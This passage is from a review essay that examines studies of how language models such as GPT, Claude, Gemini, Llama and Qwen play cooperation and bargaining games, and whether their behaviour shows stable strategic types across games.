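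Cera Palatsi and colleagues mainly wanted to reproduce a population's behaviour, and for that it doesn't matter whether Llama has a type. They consider it an advantage that they didn't need personas. But a simulation can match a population's average behaviour and still misrepresent individuals. If Llama's 20 runs stood in for 20 people, the simulation would contain no one who reliably cooperates in the Stag Hunt and defects in Snowdrift, and it would give wrong answers about how the same person behaves in both games.

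By the same test used for people, Llama has a type if a rule fitted to some of its choices predicts the others. The extended grid provides a first check. The boundary at S = T held over much of the new area but broke down where both payoffs were low.

### A player the human study did not find

Qwen needs a category of its own, because its map correlated at 0.93 with equilibrium play and Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues found no group of people who played that way. An algorithm that assigns each player to the nearest human type would still give Qwen one of the five labels, but small chance differences could determine which one, as they could for a self-interested player in Barcelona.

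It isn't clear what to call this category, because a high correlation with the equilibrium map doesn't prove that Qwen reasons about equilibria. The researchers computed that map by simulating a population in which half the players cooperate at first and the more profitable action gradually spreads. In the Stag Hunt, this puts the line between cooperation and defection at T − S = 5, the same place as for a selfish player who expects the other to choose by coin toss. The equilibrium map and the map of that selfish player's choices are identical outside Snowdrift and correlate at about 0.96 over the whole grid. Qwen might therefore be making the best reply to a random opponent, which takes only one step of reasoning.

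The two explanations make different predictions for Snowdrift. An equilibrium player's probability of cooperating would change gradually with the payoffs, while a player who treats the opponent's move as a coin toss would switch abruptly from always defecting to always cooperating. Comparing Qwen's 25 Snowdrift cooperation rates with both predictions would show which explanation fits better.

### Assigned personalities and numerical messages

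Researchers have also had models play the four games with only one payoff table per game. The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists an early example by Lorè and Heydari, who tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and found that the models' behaviour was sensitive to framing.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested whether messages between players change cooperation in GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In each game, two copies of the same model played each other, and the prompt told each copy that it was either cooperative or selfish. Neither copy knew the other's personality. Depending on the condition, the players exchanged ordinary sentences or lists of ten numbers, saw random numbers from a program, or saw no messages. The researchers ran each one-shot condition 50 times.

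When both players were cooperative and could exchange sentences, all four models cooperated at least 98% of the time in every game. That is the Trustful pattern, but it says little about the models because the prompt asked for it. The selfish personality brought out much larger differences:

| Two selfish players exchanging sentences | Cooperation in Harmony | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
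|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 2% |
| Mistral Large | 4% | about 0% |

The selfish persona produced different types in GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Even a selfish player should cooperate in Harmony, and GPT-4o nearly always did. Mistral Large almost always defected, although the prompt explained that cooperating is always better in this game. "Selfish" seems to work as a motive for GPT-4o, leading to different actions in different games, but more like an instruction to defect for Mistral Large.

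In the one-shot Snowdrift game, GPT-4o cooperated far less when assigned a selfish personality than a cooperative one, regardless of the messages exchanged. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, its choices depended partly on the type of message. Mistral Large mostly followed its assigned personality in both games. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour varied the most. When two selfish copies of it exchanged numbers instead of sentences, cooperation rose from 2% to 53% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 4% to 59% in the Stag Hunt. DeepSeek-V3 tended to cooperate even when assigned a selfish personality, but exchanging sentences reduced its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 33%, from an average of 74% in the other conditions.

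Even meaningless numbers could affect play. Two cooperative copies of Mistral Large cooperated 59% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing random numbers, compared with 95% in the other conditions. Models also responded to the content of numbers that another copy had written, which were often one payoff repeated ten times, such as a row of threes. Buscemi and colleagues found a significant relationship between the particular numbers a player received and its choice in 21 of 60 cases when the other copy had written them as messages, and in none of 53 cases when a program had generated them at random.

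Playing ten rounds instead of one raised cooperation in one model and lowered it in another. By the final round, selfish copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 that exchanged sentences cooperated 50% of the time in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, up from almost zero in the one-shot games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation among selfish copies of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 33% to 18%.

These comparisons between games have a weakness that Buscemi and colleagues partly acknowledge. The Prisoner's Dilemma used a story about prisoners, with penalties as payoffs, while the other games offered rewards. The Snowdrift and Harmony stories also made it obvious which option was cooperative. A model that behaved differently in two games might have been responding to the story as much as to the payoffs. The models also had to reply with only the name of their choice, the kind of answer that had made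 Llama look random. The experiment used only one payoff table per game, so it can't show which payoffs would make a model switch from one action to the other.

### Cooperation with similar players

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to their own, varying X from 0 to 100. The models reasoned before answering and gave a probability for each action, so a single answer could express a mixed strategy.

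In the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Six of them began to cooperate as the similarity score rose, and all six reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at 100%.

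A simple calculation explains most of this. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability s, and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 0.5. Several models wrote out calculations like this in their reasoning. (Decision theorists disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.)

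The calculation also predicts behaviour under new payoffs. If each player gets 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, the threshold falls to 20%, and with 7 extra points it falls to about 11%. Kundu and colleagues made both changes, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B approached full cooperation at scores of 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. This is better evidence of a consistent rule than a high correlation with a map, because the rule predicted choices under different payoffs.

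Five of the models then played other games:

| Game | With no mention of similarity | With a similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | High cooperation | Low scores reduced cooperation, though Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 50% |
| Chicken | Mostly a 90% chance of cooperating | Most models always cooperated, but at a score of 0% Gemini's rate was 70% and Gemma's was 0% |
| Public goods game with three players | – | Only Gemini contributed at high rates, from a score of 60%; DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%, and Claude contributed nothing |

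Chicken has the same structure as Snowdrift, and this version had a severe penalty of 10 points for each player if both defected. The mixed equilibrium is to cooperate with a probability of 90%, while the best reply to an opponent who cooperates half the time is to cooperate every time. Most of the models chose the equilibrium probability of 90%, which makes their behaviour easier to interpret than Qwen's on the Barcelona grid. They also defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated frequently in the Stag Hunt, a combination that matches none of the human types.

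The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so this pattern may show that they followed instructions well and is not evidence that they are selfish. Their cooperation at high similarity scores does not suggest generosity either. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons in the players' written reasoning, and found that a player's own payoff was important throughout, while the total payoff for everyone was mostly absent. Had they recorded only cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, six models would have appeared to become more generous as the score rose, although their instructions stayed the same.

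The ninth model was the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Buscemi and colleagues also used. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies assigned a selfish personality never cooperated when they couldn't exchange messages. In Kundu and colleagues' study, the model mixed cooperation and defection at every similarity score. The two prompts differed in the payoffs, the assigned personality and whether the model could reason before answering, so any of these might explain the difference. Buscemi and colleagues had chosen GPT-4o as their reference model because its play had been comparatively stable in earlier tests.

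## Comparing many models over many games

Testing whether models keep the same rank from game to game requires many models and many games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven companies played 38 games. The models differed greatly in how often they cooperated, and Affonso describes them as having "strategic personalities". Whether that description fits depends on how far the differences persist across games.

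### Earlier batteries and newer models

Soon after the first chatbots appeared, researchers began giving language models a battery, a fixed set of games that every subject plays. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, journal version 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 two-player, two-action games for ten rounds each. The models earned a large share of the available points in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which reward self-interest. They did worse when the players had to settle on an option that one of them liked less.

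They also tested how GPT-4 reacts to a single betrayal. When its opponent defected once and cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the third round.

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people in games about giving, trust, risk and cooperation. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, the human data came from 88,595 players, and the models were more generous than people on average. In the Turing test, the researcher draws one choice made by the model and one made by a random person, and the model wins if its choice is more common among people.

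A model can do better on this test than people do. Suppose 50% of people give away half their money, 30% give nothing and 20% give a quarter. A model that always gives half wins 50% of the time, while a second person drawn from the same population wins 31%.

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) repeated five of these games with much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model played each of seven roles 50 times. Several scored higher than people on the Turing test, because their answers bunched around the most common human choice. Such steady answers make a model's behaviour in one game easy to measure, but Saxena and colleagues averaged their results over the seven roles, so they don't report whether a model that gave more than others as a dictator also sent more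 in the trust game.

### Large differences in cooperation

Affonso sorted the 38 games into eight categories: cooperation, coordination, competition, trust, fairness, negotiation, strategic depth and risk. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the number of rounds and the full history of play so far, and labelled the actions with neutral letters in random order.

| Score | Lowest model | Highest model | Coefficient of variation |
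|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1.5% | 71.5% | 0.52 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

(The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The figure for cooperation follows from the 25 rates that Affonso lists.)

Affonso emphasises that the most cooperative model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated so rarely that a small change in its behaviour would change the ratio a lot. If it had cooperated 3% of the time instead of 1.5%, the ratio would have halved. The coefficient of variation is a fairer comparison, and by that measure cooperation still varied nearly five times as much as strategic depth.

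The cooperation score is an average over ten games, which don't all measure the same thing. Four of them are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the harshest, R is 3, T is 7 and S is 0, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Another of the ten is the El Farol Bar game, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go, so a player does best by doing what most others don't.

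The models' coordination scores are similar partly because Affonso measured coordination as the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice. In a Stag Hunt, two players who always cooperate would get a perfect score, and so would two who always defect. A pair of Optimists would therefore score the same as a pair of Pessimists, although the Stag Hunt is one of the two games in which these types behave differently.

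The other is Snowdrift, which Affonso includes as a game of risk under its other name, Chicken. Swerving is the cooperative action in this game, and the risk-taking score is the share of rounds in which a model refused to swerve. That score was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. Eleven models cooperated less than 37% of the time in the cooperation games, so at least six of these must have swerved in almost every round of Chicken. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested also defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated in Chicken. Calling such a model "uncooperative" based on one score would give a wrong prediction for Chicken.

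### Unequal opponents

The 25 cooperation rates are not directly comparable, because Affonso used two designs. Sixteen models, most of them cheap ones, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The other nine were frontier models, the most capable that their companies offered at the time. They met only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. (Fixed strategies are simple rules, such as always defecting. One of the best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.)

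The four most cooperative models all belong to the frontier group, and their opponents cooperated with them more often. Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had just cooperated in 72% of the rounds that Affonso used to measure reciprocity, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model that also played other language models. Both models cooperate far more after cooperation than after defection, so their opponents' behaviour has a large effect on how often they cooperate.

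Affonso's figures allow a rough correction for how often each model's opponents cooperated. In those rounds, Opus cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 37%, a gap of about 31 percentage points. If Haiku had responded to its opponents in the same way, but they had cooperated as often as Opus's did, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, and the gap would have shrunk to 17 points. This may overcorrect, because tit-for-tat cooperates more with a player who cooperates, so Opus's own choices led to some of the cooperation it met.

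First rounds avoid the problem because neither player has seen the other move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in all of its first rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 87%, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 13% and GPT-5 Nano in 2%. Different opponents can't explain differences of that size, so the models start with different inclinations, at least under these prompts.

The balance of the rest of the comparison is harder to judge because the stated numbers of trials don't add up. Affonso gives a total of 51,906, but also 54,560 for the first design alone and about 3,300 for the second. The list of models implies 47,969 for the first design and 3,937 for the second, which together equal the stated total. In that list, the models in the first design have between 1,529 and 4,532 trials each, although they would all have the same number if the design were complete and counted every player's trials evenly.

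### Copying the opponent, and the last round

Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected, then grouped the models by these two rates.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
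| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

A grudge-holder is a model that cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 3% of the time after defection. GPT-4.1 meets that definition, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

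The name is also doubtful for the other models in the group. Affonso compares them to a "grim trigger" player, who defects forever once the opponent has defected. But a perfect tit-for-tat player, who returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does, also never cooperates immediately after a defection. Telling the two apart requires looking at rounds in which the opponent has defected and then returned to cooperation. Akata and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4. Affonso's two rates combine rounds of this kind with rounds in which the opponent had never defected.

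Llama's figures are the strangest because it cooperated slightly more after defection than after cooperation. Affonso suggests that opponents could exploit Llama by defecting. That may be true, but the rates pool all ten cooperation games, including El Farol, where it can be sensible to do the opposite of what others did last time.

The prompt specified which round would be the last. In that round, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, because the opponent can no longer reward or punish them. People usually still cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

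| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 evidently took account of the round number. Affonso interprets Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour as a sign that it values cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that it might have failed to think about the end of the game. A player who copied the opponent's last move and ignored the round number would behave much as Opus did. For example, if opponents cooperated in about 60% of ninth rounds, Opus would cooperate in about 57% of tenth rounds, based on the conditional rates in the earlier table. A game with only one round would be a better test, because there would be no previous move to copy and no later rounds to influence.

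### From one version to the next

Affonso's results suggest that a company that uses a model in negotiations would be unwise to expect a newer version to behave in the same way. Cooperation rates fell with each newer version of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5), and of its Nano models, from 15.1% (GPT-4.1) to 1.5% (GPT-5). They rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). All of these models were in the first design, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

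Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would raise the defection rate from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. Affonso overstates this increase, warning that a firm that made the switch would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The number 33 is the ratio between the *cooperation* rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Neither company's trend continued in its frontier models. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. Saponara and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change in the Centipede game, in which players take turns either ending the game or passing. GPT-5.1 was the only model they tested that played cooperatively.

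Models of the same generation can differ just as much. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play five games against one another. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 didn't swerve in 96% of rounds of Chicken, while the 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions always swerved. Turning on extended reasoning, however, barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's average cooperation (39.3% with it and 39.8% without).

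These results make it hard to accept Affonso's conclusion that a model's cooperativeness depends mainly on which company made it. Company accounts for about 40% of the variance in the 25 published rates, but randomly assigning the models to seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. Much of the remaining evidence for a company effect comes from Anthropic, which had four of its six models in the frontier design, where opponents were friendlier. If these models have personalities, those personalities seem to be specific to versions more than to companies.

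### Whether cooperation predicts other behaviour

A personality should also appear in more than one kind of game. Affonso reports that trust scores follow a similar pattern to cooperation scores, ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B is a clear exception. It cooperated only 19.9% of the time, and only four other models cooperated less, but its trust score of 0.59 was above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's models.

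Models' cooperation rates poorly predicted how they bargained. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. When models played one another, their demands in negotiation games ranged only from 32% to 51% of the total, however cooperative they were in other games. Affonso concludes that cooperation and aggressiveness in negotiation are independent, giving the example of a model that cooperates 70% of the time without demanding less. But no model that cooperative took part in those games. The frontier models never played other models, and the most cooperative of the 16 that did cooperated 56.8% of the time.

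Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, so the two traits may not be entirely unrelated. And a low demand need not be generous, since a selfish player who expects a greedy opponent would also claim less. (Pairing the dictator and ultimatum games helps to separate these motives.)

Affonso's supplement has no table of correlations between games, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter. It does have a principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component accounts for 24.8% of the variance and the second for 10.1%. With 25 models there can be at most 24 components, which would average about 4% each, so the first is evidence of some common pattern. But the measures analysed included how predictable a model's choices were, how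 much they changed in the last round, and how it played the first round. The first component could therefore reflect how repetitive a model is as much as how cooperative it is.

Affonso's other evidence for company-wide personalities comes from the text that the models wrote while choosing. The analysis represents each model by the words it used and calculates a silhouette score, which compares the model's distance from its own company's models with its distance from other companies' models. A score near 1 means that a company's models form a tight group, and a score near 0 means that they don't. The overall score was 0.001. Anthropic's models clustered, with an average of 0.48, but OpenAI's averaged −0.60, so they were closer to other companies' models than to one another. Even Anthropic's score could come from a shared writing style, since two models can explain themselves in similar words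 and still make different choices.

Mammadli and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a pattern across games. They gave each of their ten models seven scores based on its choices, and two components accounted for 69% of the variation in those scores. The first component combines refusing to swerve in Chicken, avoiding the risky cooperative choice in a Stag Hunt, and overproducing in a game where two firms share a market. They interpret this component as competitiveness and the second as trust in the opponent.

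The 69% is less impressive than it looks, because with seven scores from only ten models, two components would probably capture more than half of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. Some of the scores are also bound to be correlated, such as how often a model cooperated in the Stag Hunt and how often both players did.

### Whether depth of reasoning is stable

The number of steps of reasoning people used in one family of games did not predict the number they used in another. The models Affonso tested all scored fairly well on strategic depth, but that score is an average over five games, so it doesn't show whether a model reasons equally deeply in each.

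One of the five may also have a faulty design. As Affonso describes it, two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars. If the requests total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower request wins, and a tie is split. The smallest possible total is 22, so the first rule never applies, and both players request 11 in equilibrium, not 15 as Affonso states. If the program followed this description, it may have scored skilled play as a mistake.

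In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) proposes that training gives a model a level of reasoning for each kind of game, and that this level stays fixed however the game develops. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size and settings. The models played a ten-round public goods game and a guessing game in which the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

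The evidence that these models don't adapt during a game is fairly strong. People's contributions to the public good fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when the prompt identified the last round, it kept contributing as before at four of the five temperature settings. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round shows that the theory doesn't hold for every newer model, and Teo accepts that larger models may be able to reason backwards from the end.

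The evidence that larger models reason more deeply is weaker. Guesses fell with size only after Teo excluded two of the six models. Four models in random order would show a perfect decline one time in 24, which gives Teo's p-value of 0.042. But if a researcher can exclude any two of six models, a random ordering will pass the test about 29% of the time. One of the excluded models, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 1 when its parameters were stored with 4 bits each and about 44.5 with 8 bits, so its apparent depth depended heavily on a technical setting.

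The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. On the level-k scale, which starts from a random average of 50, this is less than one step of reasoning. But 44.44 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100. No winning guess can be above 66.7, and if everyone realises this, none can be above 44.4. The model may therefore have taken two steps of ruling out guesses that can't win, which the level-k scale doesn't measure.

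In the public goods game, Teo measured depth by how much a model's contribution rose when it learned that others contributed more. The largest model added about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token the others contributed, as many people do. This seems to measure reciprocity, since contributing nothing is the dominant strategy and a selfish player at any level above zero would do so regardless of what the others contributed.

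Depth also varies with the difficulty of the game. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose the action that game theory recommends in 71% to 89% of cases across the full range of two-player, two-action games. For three of the models, the rate fell as the games became more complex, with correlations of about −0.4, close to the −0.44 for people. GPT-OSS, a model trained to reason before answering, was nearly always right and declined much less (−0.18). A level measured in easy games would therefore poorly predict how most of these models play hard ones.

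### Splitting the variance and predicting a new game

Data like Affonso's could answer the question about personality more directly. One can describe each choice as the sum of five parts:

choice = overall average + game + model + model-by-game + noise

The game part is high when every model tends to cooperate in that game, and the model part is high when a model generally cooperates more than others. The model-by-game part, or interaction, is a model's lasting tendency to cooperate unusually often or rarely in a particular game. Noise is the variation that remains when the same model replays the same game. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses a similar method to separate the sources of disagreement among seven language models that scored the same texts.

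If every model plays the same g games n times each, the reliability of its average score is

reliability = V<sub>model</sub> / (V<sub>model</sub> + V<sub>interaction</sub>/g + V<sub>noise</sub>/(g × n))

where each V is the variance of one part. To see what this implies, take invented variances of 0.02 for the model, 0.04 for the interaction and 0.20 for the noise in a single choice.

| Games | Plays of each game | Total plays | Reliability of the average |
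|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 38 | 5 | 190 | 0.90 |

Playing the same four games 50 times as often hardly helps, because repetition reduces only the noise, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which four games were chosen. Spreading the original 80 plays over 16 games helps much more. A battery as broad as Affonso's is therefore a good measure of a model's general level of cooperation.

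A model's average can be reliable even if its behaviour differs a lot between games. With these variances, the interaction has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so a model that cooperates 50% of the time on average could easily cooperate 70% in one game and 30% in another of the same difficulty. Knowing each model's general level exactly would explain only a third of the true variance between models in a new game (0.02 out of 0.06). In Affonso's data, the cooperation rates of Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 34 points between trials, but the trials differed in both game and opponent, so it isn't clear how much of this variation came from each.

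Types such as the Optimist and the Pessimist, who cooperate equally often but in different games, would appear in the interaction between model and game. A large interaction would be evidence against a single trait of cooperativeness, but it would not show whether models have types.

To test whether models' strategic types stay consistent across games, a researcher could leave one game out, fit a description of each model to its play in the others, and predict how it plays the missing game. The simplest baseline predicts that each model will play like the average of the other models in that game. A second baseline adjusts this average for the model's general level of cooperation. If a prediction based on types is no more accurate than the second baseline, the types add nothing. The type vectors that Jackson and colleagues fitted to people may not have predicted play better than even the simple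 average.

When testing predictions, the researcher should hold out whole families of games. Affonso's battery has four Prisoner's Dilemmas, and predicting one from the other three would prove very little. The researcher should also hold out related models together, because data from an earlier version of a model may make its successor look more predictable than an unfamiliar model would be.

Affonso has published every choice, so anyone can attempt this. All 25 models played the fixed strategies, so restricting the analysis to those trials would remove the largest inequality between the two groups. But the frontier models played only one trial per opponent, which is too few to distinguish noise from a model's lasting response to a particular opponent. More runs would help. In a single-round game, Mammadli and colleagues kept getting better at telling pairs of models apart until they had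 about 150 runs against each opponent.

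## Bargaining games that separate generosity from strategy

Affonso found no link between how often models cooperated and how much they demanded, but a modest demand can come from kindness or from fear of refusal. Researchers can separate these motives by giving the same player two games that differ only in what the other player can do.

### One offer, two motives

Suppose two proposers, Ann and Ben, each offer 40 out of 100 in an ultimatum game. In a dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, Ann still gives 40 but Ben gives only 5. The risk of rejection explains 35 of the 40 Ben offered in the ultimatum game, and apparently none of Ann's offer.

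Ben's offer makes sense even if he cares almost entirely about money. If he thinks 95% of responders would accept 40 and 50% would accept 5, he expects to earn 57 on average by offering 40 and 47.5 by offering 5. If he thought 80% would accept 5, he would expect to earn 76 from the lower offer and would offer 5 in both games. A difference of zero therefore doesn't prove that a player is generous. Nor does it prove that Ann ignores the threat, since she may have no need to raise an offer that most people accept.

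A player who offers *less* when the responder can refuse is harder to explain. Ann chose 40 as a dictator, so she presumably likes that division best. Offering 20 in the ultimatum game would give her a division she likes less and probably raise the risk of rejection. The same reasoning applies to anyone with fixed preferences about how to divide the money, whether selfish or generous.

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the ultimatum and dictator games and found significantly different results when players received real money. They concluded that fairness alone couldn't explain the offers. When players weren't paid, the ultimatum game results failed to replicate. This is a reason for caution about language models, which aren't paid either.

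### Ten models with and without a threat

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games for stakes of 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 rupees. They told the models that the player already had either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times for each of the 20 combinations of game, stake and starting wealth.

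The first four stakes came from an experiment in north-east India, where the largest, 20,000 rupees, was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The 458 human proposers offered an average of 24% at the lowest stake and 12% at the highest. These offers are low for an ultimatum game, perhaps partly because the instructions encouraged low offers.

| Model | Average share given as dictator | Average share offered in the ultimatum game |
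|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(These are simple averages of the means at the five stakes. The model identifiers in the paper's appendix suggest that "GPT-5.1" was really GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.)

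Only the first five models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators, and GPT-3.5 Turbo offered less than it gave at the highest stake. Opus is the most like Ben, because when the recipient couldn't refuse, it gave less than half of what it offered in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as a dictator and most often offered one rupee in the ultimatum game, though it sometimes offered more after reasoning about how little a responder would accept.

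Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5) offered more than people did at every stake that people had played. The averages hide some strange changes from one stake to the next. As a dictator, GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20 rupees in every run and exactly a fifth of 2,000. A fixed degree of generosity seems unlikely to produce either pattern.

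### Generosity, indifference or a habit of halving

GPT-4 offered less than half as much when the responder could refuse as when the responder had to accept. A model that failed to notice this difference would offer about the same in both games, so the result counts against Polachek and colleagues' conclusion that the other five models, including GPT-4, failed to distinguish them.

Generosity doesn't explain this either. GPT-4 gave close to half as a dictator at every stake but offered less when the recipient could reject the offer, and a generous player has no reason to do that. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave too little in both games to be called generous.

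A third possibility is that models learn a norm of equal division from their training text. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory in which dictators feel psychological discomfort when they give less than the norm requires, depending on how far they depart from an equal split and how inclined they are to follow rules. This norm could explain why GPT-4 gives 49% as a dictator, but not why it would abandon the norm in the ultimatum game, where unequal offers are riskier.

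The wording of the prompts is a more likely cause. Both prompts point out that giving the minimum leaves the proposer with the most money. The ultimatum prompt adds a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, which implies that low offers won't be rejected. (The experimenters in India chose this language so that responders would receive some low offers.) In one run, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the instructions were "pushing towards the rational choice". A model that readily follows advice could easily offer less in the ultimatum game because the advice there is more persuasive.

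Another result supports this explanation. Both prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated that instruction at the end of a second version of the ultimatum game, Kimi K1.5's average offer rose from about 5% to about 35%, as much as it gave as a dictator. Repeating one sentence therefore changed the offer about as much as switching games did. A fairer comparison would use identical text except for the sentence saying whether the responder can refuse.

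Changing the price of giving would help distinguish generosity from a norm. Suppose a dictator has 100 and the experimenter multiplies any gift by four. Someone who cares about the total should give more than before, while someone who always halves the money should still give 50. A player who wants equal final amounts should give only 20, which leaves both players with 80.

### What a second mover reveals

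*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in both roles of simplified two-action trust and ultimatum games and of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. GPT-4o played each game with six sets of payoffs, in 50 sessions, and stated what it expected others to do. The study compared GPT-4o with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

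As the first mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. That rate could reflect generosity, a liking for equality, or confidence that the other player would reciprocate. Its replies as the second mover are more informative, because they don't depend on expectations. In one version, R was 45, T was 90, P was 15 and S was 10:

| First mover's action | If GPT-4o cooperates | If GPT-4o defects | GPT-4o cooperated |
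|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 45 for each | 90 for itself, 10 for the other | 90% |
| Defects | 10 for itself, 90 for the other | 15 for each | 2% |

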